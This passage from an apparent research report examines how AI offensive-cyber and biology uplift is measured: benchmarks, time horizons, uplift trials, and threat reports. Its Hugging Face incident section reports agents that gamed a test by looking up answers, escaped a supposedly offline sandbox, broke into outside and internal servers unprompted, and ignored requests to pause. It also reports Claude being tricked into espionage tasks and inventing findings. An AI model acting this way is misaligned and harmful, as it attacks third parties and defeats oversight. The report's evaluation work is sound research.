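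Multilevel splitting is closer to the milestone method because it breaks a rare event into a series of more likely ones and takes new samples at each level. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to a model's internal activations, which avoids some of the computation that importance sampling requires. The accuracy of this approach depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations, rather than on a prepared starting state.

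### Item response theory

CAISI takes another approach, which is to estimate a model's general ability from many tasks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. For a model $i$ with ability $\theta_i$ and a task $j$ with difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

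On CAISI's published scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 50% chance has odds of 1, and 400 more points would raise its chance to 91%. When success is rare, the chance itself rises nearly tenfold. A 0.8% chance would rise to 7.5% with 400 more points and to 45% with 800.

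In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored the model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 across five subjects, including cybersecurity. The 460-point gap corresponds to 14 times the odds of success, so GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI uses the simplest version of the theory, in which a model with more points has the advantage on every task. Mythos Preview captured far more ExploitBench flags than GPT-5.5, but on CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of 285 hard hacking-contest tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. GPT-5.5's lead on CTF-Archive could be chance, but the gap between the models still differs across the two tests. A single score does not show such differences, which matter if an attack requires both exploit building and movement through a network.

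It is not clear how graded results enter the scale. CAISI's May account of the method covered answers that are either correct or incorrect, but its cyber score includes ExploitBench, for which it reports the share of flags. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, where it completed no exploits. If only complete exploits had counted, the model would have failed every task and the formula would have given no finite best estimate of its ability. Partial results therefore almost certainly counted in some form, unless CAISI constrained the estimate in another way.

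The choice matters because the 16 flags for one bug are not independent. A model that reaches the later flags has usually passed the earlier ones too. Treating them as 16 separate questions would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Some versions of item response theory handle questions with more than two possible scores. Smarter Balanced, which produces school tests in the United States, uses one called the generalized partial credit model for these questions. CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller description of its own method.

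Whatever version CAISI uses, a score can give the odds of completing a whole attack only if someone knows how difficult the attack is on the same scale. If every model has failed the attack, the data show only that its difficulty is high.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research non-profit METR, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed with a given probability. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and models are usually much faster than people on tasks they can do.

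UK AISI uses the method for its narrow cyber tasks. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated times for the rest, instead of relying on first-solve times from contests. For example, AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes for 80% success with 2.5 million tokens per task. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, ran a similar study with ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models in that study had a horizon of about three hours for 50% success with two million tokens.

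| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks since late 2024, estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber tasks since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, software tasks since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

When AISI left out any one model, its 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and in May 2026 AISI could not say whether they marked a new, faster trend. All these figures predate GPT-6 Astra.

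These tests are now too easy to measure the best models precisely. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always solved AISI's six longest tasks even under a low token cap, so the upper limits on their horizons are very high. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. As METR's tasks become too easy, its results also depend more on its method of analysis. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

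Even within the measurable range, a horizon is imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A model could therefore fail at an unfamiliar kind of task within an attack long before the attack's total length becomes a problem.

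A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds about half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR's GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, two attempts at each would solve about three quarters of the tasks. With the observed pattern, even unlimited attempts would solve only about two thirds. An attacker who can choose among many targets may be satisfied with the easy third, but one who needs a particular target may gain nothing from trying again.

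### Partial scores and the cost of success

Standard time horizons use pass or fail results, so a model that completes most of an attack gets no credit. A July 2026 note by METR describes a continuous version, which compares a model's partial score with how long a person would need to reach the same score. For Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, evaluators would need to know how long an expert takes to reach step 17. They would have to time experts throughout the attack, since the 20-hour estimate covers only the complete attack. The continuous version gets more information from each run, but it still doesn't estimate the model's chance of finishing the attack.

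METR also compares ways to account for spending. Evaluators usually report each model's score at one fixed budget, which works when extra spending makes little difference. When scores keep rising with spending, as they did on The Last Ones, evaluators can instead report how much spending a model needs to reach a chosen score, or how fast its score rises with spending. The first measure gives little information about models that only ever get partway, because they have no finite cost of reaching the chosen score.

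METR describes a measure for complete attacks that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. A full-length run with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs roughly $85, so a 0.8% chance of success would mean an average cost of about $10,600 per successful attack. That figure holds only if the attempts are independent and the 0.8% is correct.

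## Controlled trials of people working with AI help

The estimates so far describe a model working alone. Many attackers would use it as an assistant, and a model that fails a test by itself might still help a person succeed. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have AI help with similar people who don't. Two of the largest uplift studies in dangerous fields, one in a biology laboratory and one using hacking exercises, reported results in 2026. In both, AI seemed to help most with the early stages, but neither showed that it helped more people finish.

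### How an uplift study works

Researchers recruit participants and randomly assign them to work with AI or to a control group, which gets ordinary tools, usually the internet without chatbots. If participants chose their own group, those who picked AI might also be more skilled or motivated. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, so a large gap in the results probably comes from the AI. The researchers also register an endpoint, the result they will compare, before they see any data, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards.

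*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such studies. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Several problems the interviewees described make a finding of "no uplift" hard to interpret. People in the control group can secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference. A company may update its model halfway through, and participants who have never used AI may get little from it until they have practised. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives. A study also has to restrict people to a few routes, and finding no uplift on those doesn't rule it out on others.

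The number of participants limits what a study can detect. Let $p_1$ be the success rate without AI and $p_2$ the rate with it. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, using a test at the 5% level that only asks whether AI helps, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. The rarer success is, the more people it takes to detect the same proportional gain.

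| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 43 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,527 |

Completing the whole chain is the most meaningful endpoint, because an attacker who stops early may do no harm, though it is often the least informative because nearly everyone fails. Suppose a chain has three stages, people pass each stage half the time, and AI raises the rate at one stage to 70%. A study of that stage alone would need 99 people per group to detect the increase. Completion of the whole chain would rise only from 12.5% to 17.5%, which would take about 870 people per group to detect.

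A continuous score is one way around this problem. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a program run faster, so everyone could make some measurable progress. METR randomly gave each participant either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to make the progress the others made in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Comparing two models also avoids keeping a control group away from AI, but it doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. And few attacks have a natural measure like running time, on which every small improvement is worth something.

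### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge would help beginners do practical work. Most of the team works at Active Site, a research organisation that runs laboratory trials.

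The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group. Participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

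The main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The last column gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (preparatory) | 78% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 0.06 |
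| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.76 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core tasks together, the 95% interval includes everything from AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of the rate without it to AI raising that rate 2.6-fold. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result when so few finish.

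Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which required about 75 people in each group, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the completion rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not have a very large effect on these novices, but poor evidence against a moderate effect.

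#### Planned and unplanned analyses

The team registered the main endpoint and a milestone for each task before the participants started. They also specified the comparisons for individual tasks in advance. They registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had begun, but before they knew who was in which group. By then they had replaced the original statistical test with one better suited to rare successes, and lowered the threshold for success in virus production to a fifth of the original. Because they made these changes blind, they could not have used them to favour one group.

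The strongest result for a single task comes from the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions. In this planned supporting analysis, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without it (P = 0.025). But leaving out people who dropped out partly undoes the random assignment, and the team did not adjust for testing several tasks, so one result of this size could easily be luck. In a planned exploratory analysis of speed over the whole trial, participants with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (interval 1 to 11 days).

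After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, they also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the last step of molecular cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because an advantage at the start of a task can produce a lead at every later step. ExploitBench's flags are not independent either. When the team modelled how far each person got, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

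The trial left out several parts of a real attempt. The team supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one process. The models have also improved since, and people have had more practice with them.

### RAND's trial of hacking with chatbots

The closest equivalent in computer security is a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for UK AISI, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND gave three attack chains to 157 people, who were either novices or had a technical background. The chains covered network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half the participants could use AI, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half could not.

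The differences in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and five points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The trial was too small to show whether the 18-point difference was real. If AI raised completion from 20% to 38%, detecting that would take about 105 novices in each group by the formula above, and each half of the trial had only about 79 people of all skill levels.

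Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. They are also hard to interpret, because the people who finish are no longer a random sample. If AI helps some slower people finish who would otherwise have given up, the comparison understates the speed-up for everyone else.

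Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people get from models with safeguards on. Someone running an open-weight model with safeguards removed might get more help.

#### The same challenges three months later

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. In the original trial, people had eight hours and a chatbot, and most failed the harder challenges.

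The agents reflected what AI could do in April 2026, about three months after the trial ended. By the time RAND published the trial's results on May 28, those results were already a poor guide to what a novice could do. It is unclear how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting the model act instead of only advising. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now carry out these attacks. The simple prompts make this a reasonable inference, but they tested it themselves and did not recruit new novices.

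### Other evidence from computer security

The clearest positive result concerns a much earlier stage, when attackers often have to work out what a program does without its source code (reverse engineering). In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs to analyse, and randomly chose which one each person would analyse with AI help. AI raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing.

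*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) defines this rate as the person's score divided by the time taken. A novice who understood no more than before but took half as long would show a 100% gain, so the result does not show that understanding doubled. Counting what people produced would also have been misleading, because participants with AI recovered at least 66% more names, comments and other details of the original program, but most of what the AI recovered was unhelpful. The AI's false findings sometimes made experts worse at identifying flaws.

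Results from a hacking contest suggest that AI helps skilled people more, the reverse of what RAND and Basque and colleagues found. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day Hack The Box contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The two trials are stronger evidence on this point, even though they are far smaller, because the contest teams were not assigned at random, and weak teams that used AI may have differed from weak teams that did not.

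The choice of endpoint, such as speed or number of solves, can also change how teams rank in contests. Pogorelec (2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*) reports that in a later Hack The Box benchmark, teams with AI solved challenges faster, while the best human team solved more of them.

### Whether early progress is real uplift

Hong and colleagues argue that getting further matters even when people don't finish, because someone who reaches a late step may be more likely to succeed eventually. The opposing view is that AI only gets people more quickly to the step that stops them. As a rough check, the table shows how many people in each group passed the milestone in three of the tasks, and how many of those finished.

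| Task | Passed the milestone, without AI | Of these, finished | Passed the milestone, with AI | Of these, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 42 (86%) | 58 | 53 (91%) |
| Molecular cloning | 18 | 14 (78%) | 22 | 12 (55%) |
| RNA quantification | 7 | 5 (71%) | 14 | 8 (57%) |

In cell culture, the AI group's lead lasted to the end. In molecular cloning, four more people passed the milestone with AI than without it, but two fewer finished, as the opposing view predicts. But the numbers are small, and these percentages do not compare equivalent groups. If AI helps weaker participants get to the milestone, a smaller share of those who reach it will finish, even if AI harms nobody's chances.

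In the remaining task, virus production, ten people in each group passed the milestone, but 14 people with AI met the criterion for success, compared with nine in the other group. At least four of the 14 must have succeeded without passing the milestone. The milestone alone would have shown no difference between the groups.

A lead in time can also become a higher completion rate if people sometimes pass the hard step by trying again. Suppose each try takes two days and works 5% of the time. Someone who reaches the step with ten days left has a 23% chance of passing it, and someone who arrives six days earlier has a 34% chance. The extra days don't help if the person lacks something that more tries won't supply.

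#### What stopped people in the cloning task

Hong and colleagues' step-by-step record seemed to show that people in the cloning task failed mainly at the hands-on work. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 asked for the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. In their final attempt, only 29 people used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original record implied.

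The original record gave people credit for a choice they had not really made, much as a guessed answer can earn credit on a Cybench subtask. The correction changes the forecast, because choosing the materials is a task for a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may have been more capable. The counts cover only the AI group, so they do not show whether people without AI chose better or worse.

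*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers weak protection. The reanalysis, which SecureBio carried out with RAND, partly supports this, since the hands-on step stopped fewer people than it had seemed to. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not finish. Participants in both groups also named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that a chatbot's text did not.

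Knowledge alone is easier for AI to supply. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people at a computer instead of a laboratory bench, and novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

#### Starting more people on an attack

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills or the motivation to continue, and contrast it with a boost at every stage. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without AI, and the early help did not help people finish. Early help could still matter across a large population, because if more people start an attack, it is more likely that one of them has the skill to finish.

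People who work with AI help may give up once the AI stops being useful. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. An attacker would normally keep access to the chatbot, so the result applies only to a stage where the chatbot can't help.

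The evidence so far suggests that early progress should count as uplift when people can pass the remaining steps by trying again, as seems to have happened in cell culture. When nearly everyone stops at the same point, early progress is weak evidence of present danger until something removes the obstacle. In RAND's challenges, agents removed it after about three months, and they did not need the novices' progress.

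### People and models that complete each other's stages

Testing a model alone can also understate the danger, because a person may be able to do the one thing the model can't. Suppose an attack has three stages. A model passes each of the first two 90% of the time and the third 2% of the time, while a person passes each of the first two 10% of the time and the third 90%. Alone, the model completes 1.6% of attacks and the person 0.9%. If each does the stages they are good at and the handover works perfectly, together they complete 73%.

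Real pairs will lose something when work passes between person and model, but several results show that the effect exists. In Wiles, Krayer and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, 573 consultants attempted data science tasks that were outside their own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Those who had ChatGPT scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Scoring the model alone would have recorded failure on tasks where it helped people. The consultants were no better at answering technical questions afterwards without ChatGPT, so the gain came from the person and model working together.

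In hacking, the missing stage is often deciding what to attack. CTech's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* describes how the two security companies tested AI agents on ten scenarios. The agents attacked quickly and cheaply when a person gave them a clearly defined target, but did much worse when they had to choose targets and set priorities themselves. Someone with a particular victim in mind has already chosen the target, so the agents' score with a defined target better indicates the danger from that person.

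An AI model's partner can also be another model. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model continue an attack that a different model had left unfinished, which saved time and money. Two models that each complete half of a chain could therefore be more dangerous together than either score suggests, provided that they fail at different stages. KEX-bench's results are consistent with this, since models given a finished proof of concept succeeded about three times as often as those without one.

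The consultancy Booz Allen goes further in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), arguing that evaluating models in isolation materially understates the risk. This is not always true, because a person can also make a capable model less effective, as when novices don't ask the right question or can't tell that an answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason models that beat experts on written tests helped beginners so little in the laboratory. In Basque and colleagues' study, the model's false findings instead misled experts who might have done better alone.

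How much a model's partial result understates what a person and the model can do together therefore depends on the person's skill. A novice can supply a target or a stolen password, or carry out manual steps, but can't complete the last stages of a browser exploit. An experienced exploit developer could, and a model's half-built exploit might save that person weeks of work or no time at all. Neither RAND's trial nor Basque and colleagues' gave experts a model's unfinished exploits to complete, and the expert in the best-of-N method only chooses among the model's own suggestions. A trial in which experts tried to finish a model's partial exploits would show directly how much a model that reaches the middle tiers of a test like ExploitBench helps an attacker.

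## Reports of AI use in real attacks

AI companies have described some real attacks in enough detail to show which stages the attackers chose to give to a model. In a trial, researchers make that choice, so these reports are the most direct evidence of what models do for attackers outside a test. However, the companies have an interest in how people see the danger, and they can describe only the attacks that someone noticed.

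### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group's system split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and gave them to many copies of Claude. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

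Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved to further machines and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and decided whether Claude should go ahead with attacking a system, using stolen passwords to spread, and taking data out. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes. In an example of data theft, the times were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes.

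The 80% to 90% figure is a share of effort that Anthropic inferred from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and doesn't mean that Claude could have completed that much of the campaign alone. The few minutes of human review may have mattered a great deal, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as important discoveries. In a benchmark, a false claim earns no credit and the run continues, but an attacker who believes one can lose hours or alert the target by trying a bad password.

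Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into roughly one target in six. The true rate could be higher, because Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and may not have confirmed every intrusion. An intelligence service might consider the whole campaign worthwhile if it got into even one government agency. The group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools, so its main advance was getting a model to link the stages of an attack, rather than improving any single stage.

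### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test that counts only complete exploits, on several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere and used a message board they had improvised on an internal server to share what they found. About 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

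The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in software that supplied program packages. On July 10, one of them found login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The next day, agents exploited two previously unknown flaws to obtain more credentials and run commands on Hugging Face's servers. By July 12 they had administrator-level access in several groups of servers. They also attacked OpenAI's own network and had full control of a research cluster there by July 19. An internal research model, similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

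Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with public models. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The harm was limited partly because defenders responded and partly because the agents sought only test answers.

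The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI found that most of them had already got the correct flag by cheating. They had read that ExploitGym also checks whether a model used the intended flaw, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

An agent stuck on an ExploitGym task could therefore score zero for lack of an exploit, or full marks for a flag it had looked up, while taking part in a serious intrusion. This mismatch arises partly because each task specifies the flaw that the model must exploit. Outside the test, the agents could choose any target and any route, and an exposed password was as useful to them as an exploit. They also pooled their work across runs that were meant to be separate, and the agents that drove the incident used very large amounts of reasoning. A score from isolated attempts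 on a fixed budget would understate what such a group can do.

In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the incident implied that the abilities UK AISI measures on its cyber ranges apply in real settings. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, since the agents linked many steps across networks that nobody had built for them, but it gives no success rate. Some agents also disrupted others' work and ignored requests to pause, which would have been a serious weakness if stealth had mattered.

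### Long attacks without human direction

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review published in February, said that AI could not reliably run long attacks alone. The evidence at the time supported this, since GTG-1002 had needed people at each turning point and no model had yet finished The Last Ones.

The statement is now out of date for simulated networks, because newer models have finished both The Last Ones and the much harder Zero Energy. Outside simulations, the Hugging Face intrusion was a long attack that no person directed.

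*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used an AI system called exploit_agent. Google must mean the first that people launched deliberately, since the Hugging Face intrusion came four months earlier. Otto adds that the tools favored speed over stealth and left noisy traces even when they succeeded.

It remains unclear whether AI can carry out such attacks reliably against a defended organisation. Hugging Face detected its intruders, and an attack that leaves obvious traces works best where nobody is monitoring for one. GPT-6 Astra's middling score on Irregular's evasion challenges also suggests that AI may struggle to avoid detection.

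### Stages that recur in the 2026 threat reports

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the broadest data on which stages attackers use AI for. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to the ATT&CK catalogue.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
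|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Hiding code or files from detection | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
| Weakening the target's defences | 55% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

The figure for movement through a network may be low for reasons other than Claude's ability. An attacker can ask for help with this step only after getting into a network, and many of these people may never have got that far. Others may have preferred to do it themselves.

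The number of techniques an account used did not identify the most dangerous attackers. The median account used 16. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 still got the maximum risk score of 100 because it had connected its techniques into an attack that ran mostly without human involvement.

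That risk score is a form of partial credit. Guru and colleagues add up points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They chose not to multiply these because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise. Accounts that used Claude to move through networks scored 10.5 points higher on average than the rest, partly because the scoring gives such activities more weight.

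Other companies' reports mostly agree about the early stages of an attack. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, deception and malware development. The May edition found that attackers, like ordinary users, most often asked models for help with research and troubleshooting.

Reports from the autumn describe later stages more often. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports the company's warning that AI has cut the time an attack takes after the initial break-in to minutes. Geller (2026), in *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says*, describes the automation of ransomware attacks. In most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack.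 The table compares four of these operations.

| Attackers | What AI did | What people did | How they got in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Ran phishing, rebuilt malware that security products had detected, sorted stolen data | Refined the automated workflows and directed movement through networks | Mainly deceptive sign-in requests and stolen credentials |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Explored networks, wrote scripts, extracted data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Mostly stolen credentials |
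| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | Searched for flaws and built exploits around the clock | Built the workflows and took part in intrusions | Weak or stolen credentials, exposed systems and exploits |
| GTG-50029, a lone political activist | Reconnaissance, code review, exploit development | Chose political targets and managed the agents | A new exploit and exposed systems |

In these operations, people still chose the targets and often reviewed what the AI had taken. This fits Wiz and Irregular's finding that agents did much worse when they had to choose targets themselves.

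### Exploits built with AI

Attackers have used exploits that AI helped to build, but few cases are confirmed. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed a criminal group had developed with AI. It bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google had high confidence that a model was involved because the code had a textbook style and its comments included an invented CVSS score.

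The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets at once, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with the plan. The case is good evidence of capability because the exploit worked, but weak evidence of harm because there are no known victims.

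GTG-50029, the activist in the table, is a clearer case of harm. In the spring of 2026, the activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. The exploit created an administrator account without a password and, according to Anthropic, worked on at least four victims' websites. GTG-10007's automated research produced working exploits for several families of network and security appliances, and the group also tried to exploit appliances belonging to government organisations. Anthropic does not say how many of those attempts succeeded. By November, Arghire (2026) had reported attacks in which an AI system turned flaws into exploits on its own (*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*).

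Google's case was a mistake in the program's logic, and the WordPress flaw let the attacker interfere with the site's installation process. Neither of these first two exploits required the long series of steps from a memory error to code execution that ExploitBench grades. A model that gets no further than the middle tiers of a browser test may therefore still be able to build exploits that criminals can use.

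### Kimi K3 and Redis

A claim from July 2026 seems to contradict Kimi K3's test results. The Stack reports that researchers, including a co-founder of the security company Fuzzland, said agents running the model found 19 unknown flaws in the database program Redis in 90 minutes, then turned one into a working exploit in 27 minutes. In the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, the same model did not complete an exploit for any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws.

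Public evidence supports part of the claim. According to The Stack, working exploits that ran commands on standard versions of Redis appeared in public, and Redis issued seven security releases on July 23. But in *Security update*, Redis's response, Means (2026) found evidence for only three of the 19 flaws, all of which other researchers had already reported to Redis. Kimi K3 could still have found those three independently, but no public evidence supports the total of 19, and the only source for the 27-minute figure is the researchers who made the claim.

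The exploits are also less useful to an attacker than the headlines suggest. Chaos Labs' *Open Model Offensive Cyber* explains that they require access to the database and permission to load specially prepared data, so they do not work on every Redis server an attacker can reach. One of the flaws was closely related to an earlier one that developers thought they had fixed, which may have given the model or the researchers a good place to look. It is unclear how much the researchers contributed beyond choosing the target.

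The two results are also compatible because zero successes on 41 flaws is consistent with a true success rate of up to 8.6% on similar flaws. At that rate, someone who tried 19 flaws would have an 82% chance of exploiting at least one, if the attempts were independent. The researchers needed only one success on a program of their choice, while ExploitBench gave the model a fixed set of flaws in one of the best-protected programs in common use.

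### Attacks that need no exploit

In many damaging attacks, the attacker never builds an exploit. Microsoft (2026) describes identity as central to modern cyber risk and legitimate access as a threat in itself, because an intruder with a real employee's account can look like that employee. Verizon's breach data support this.

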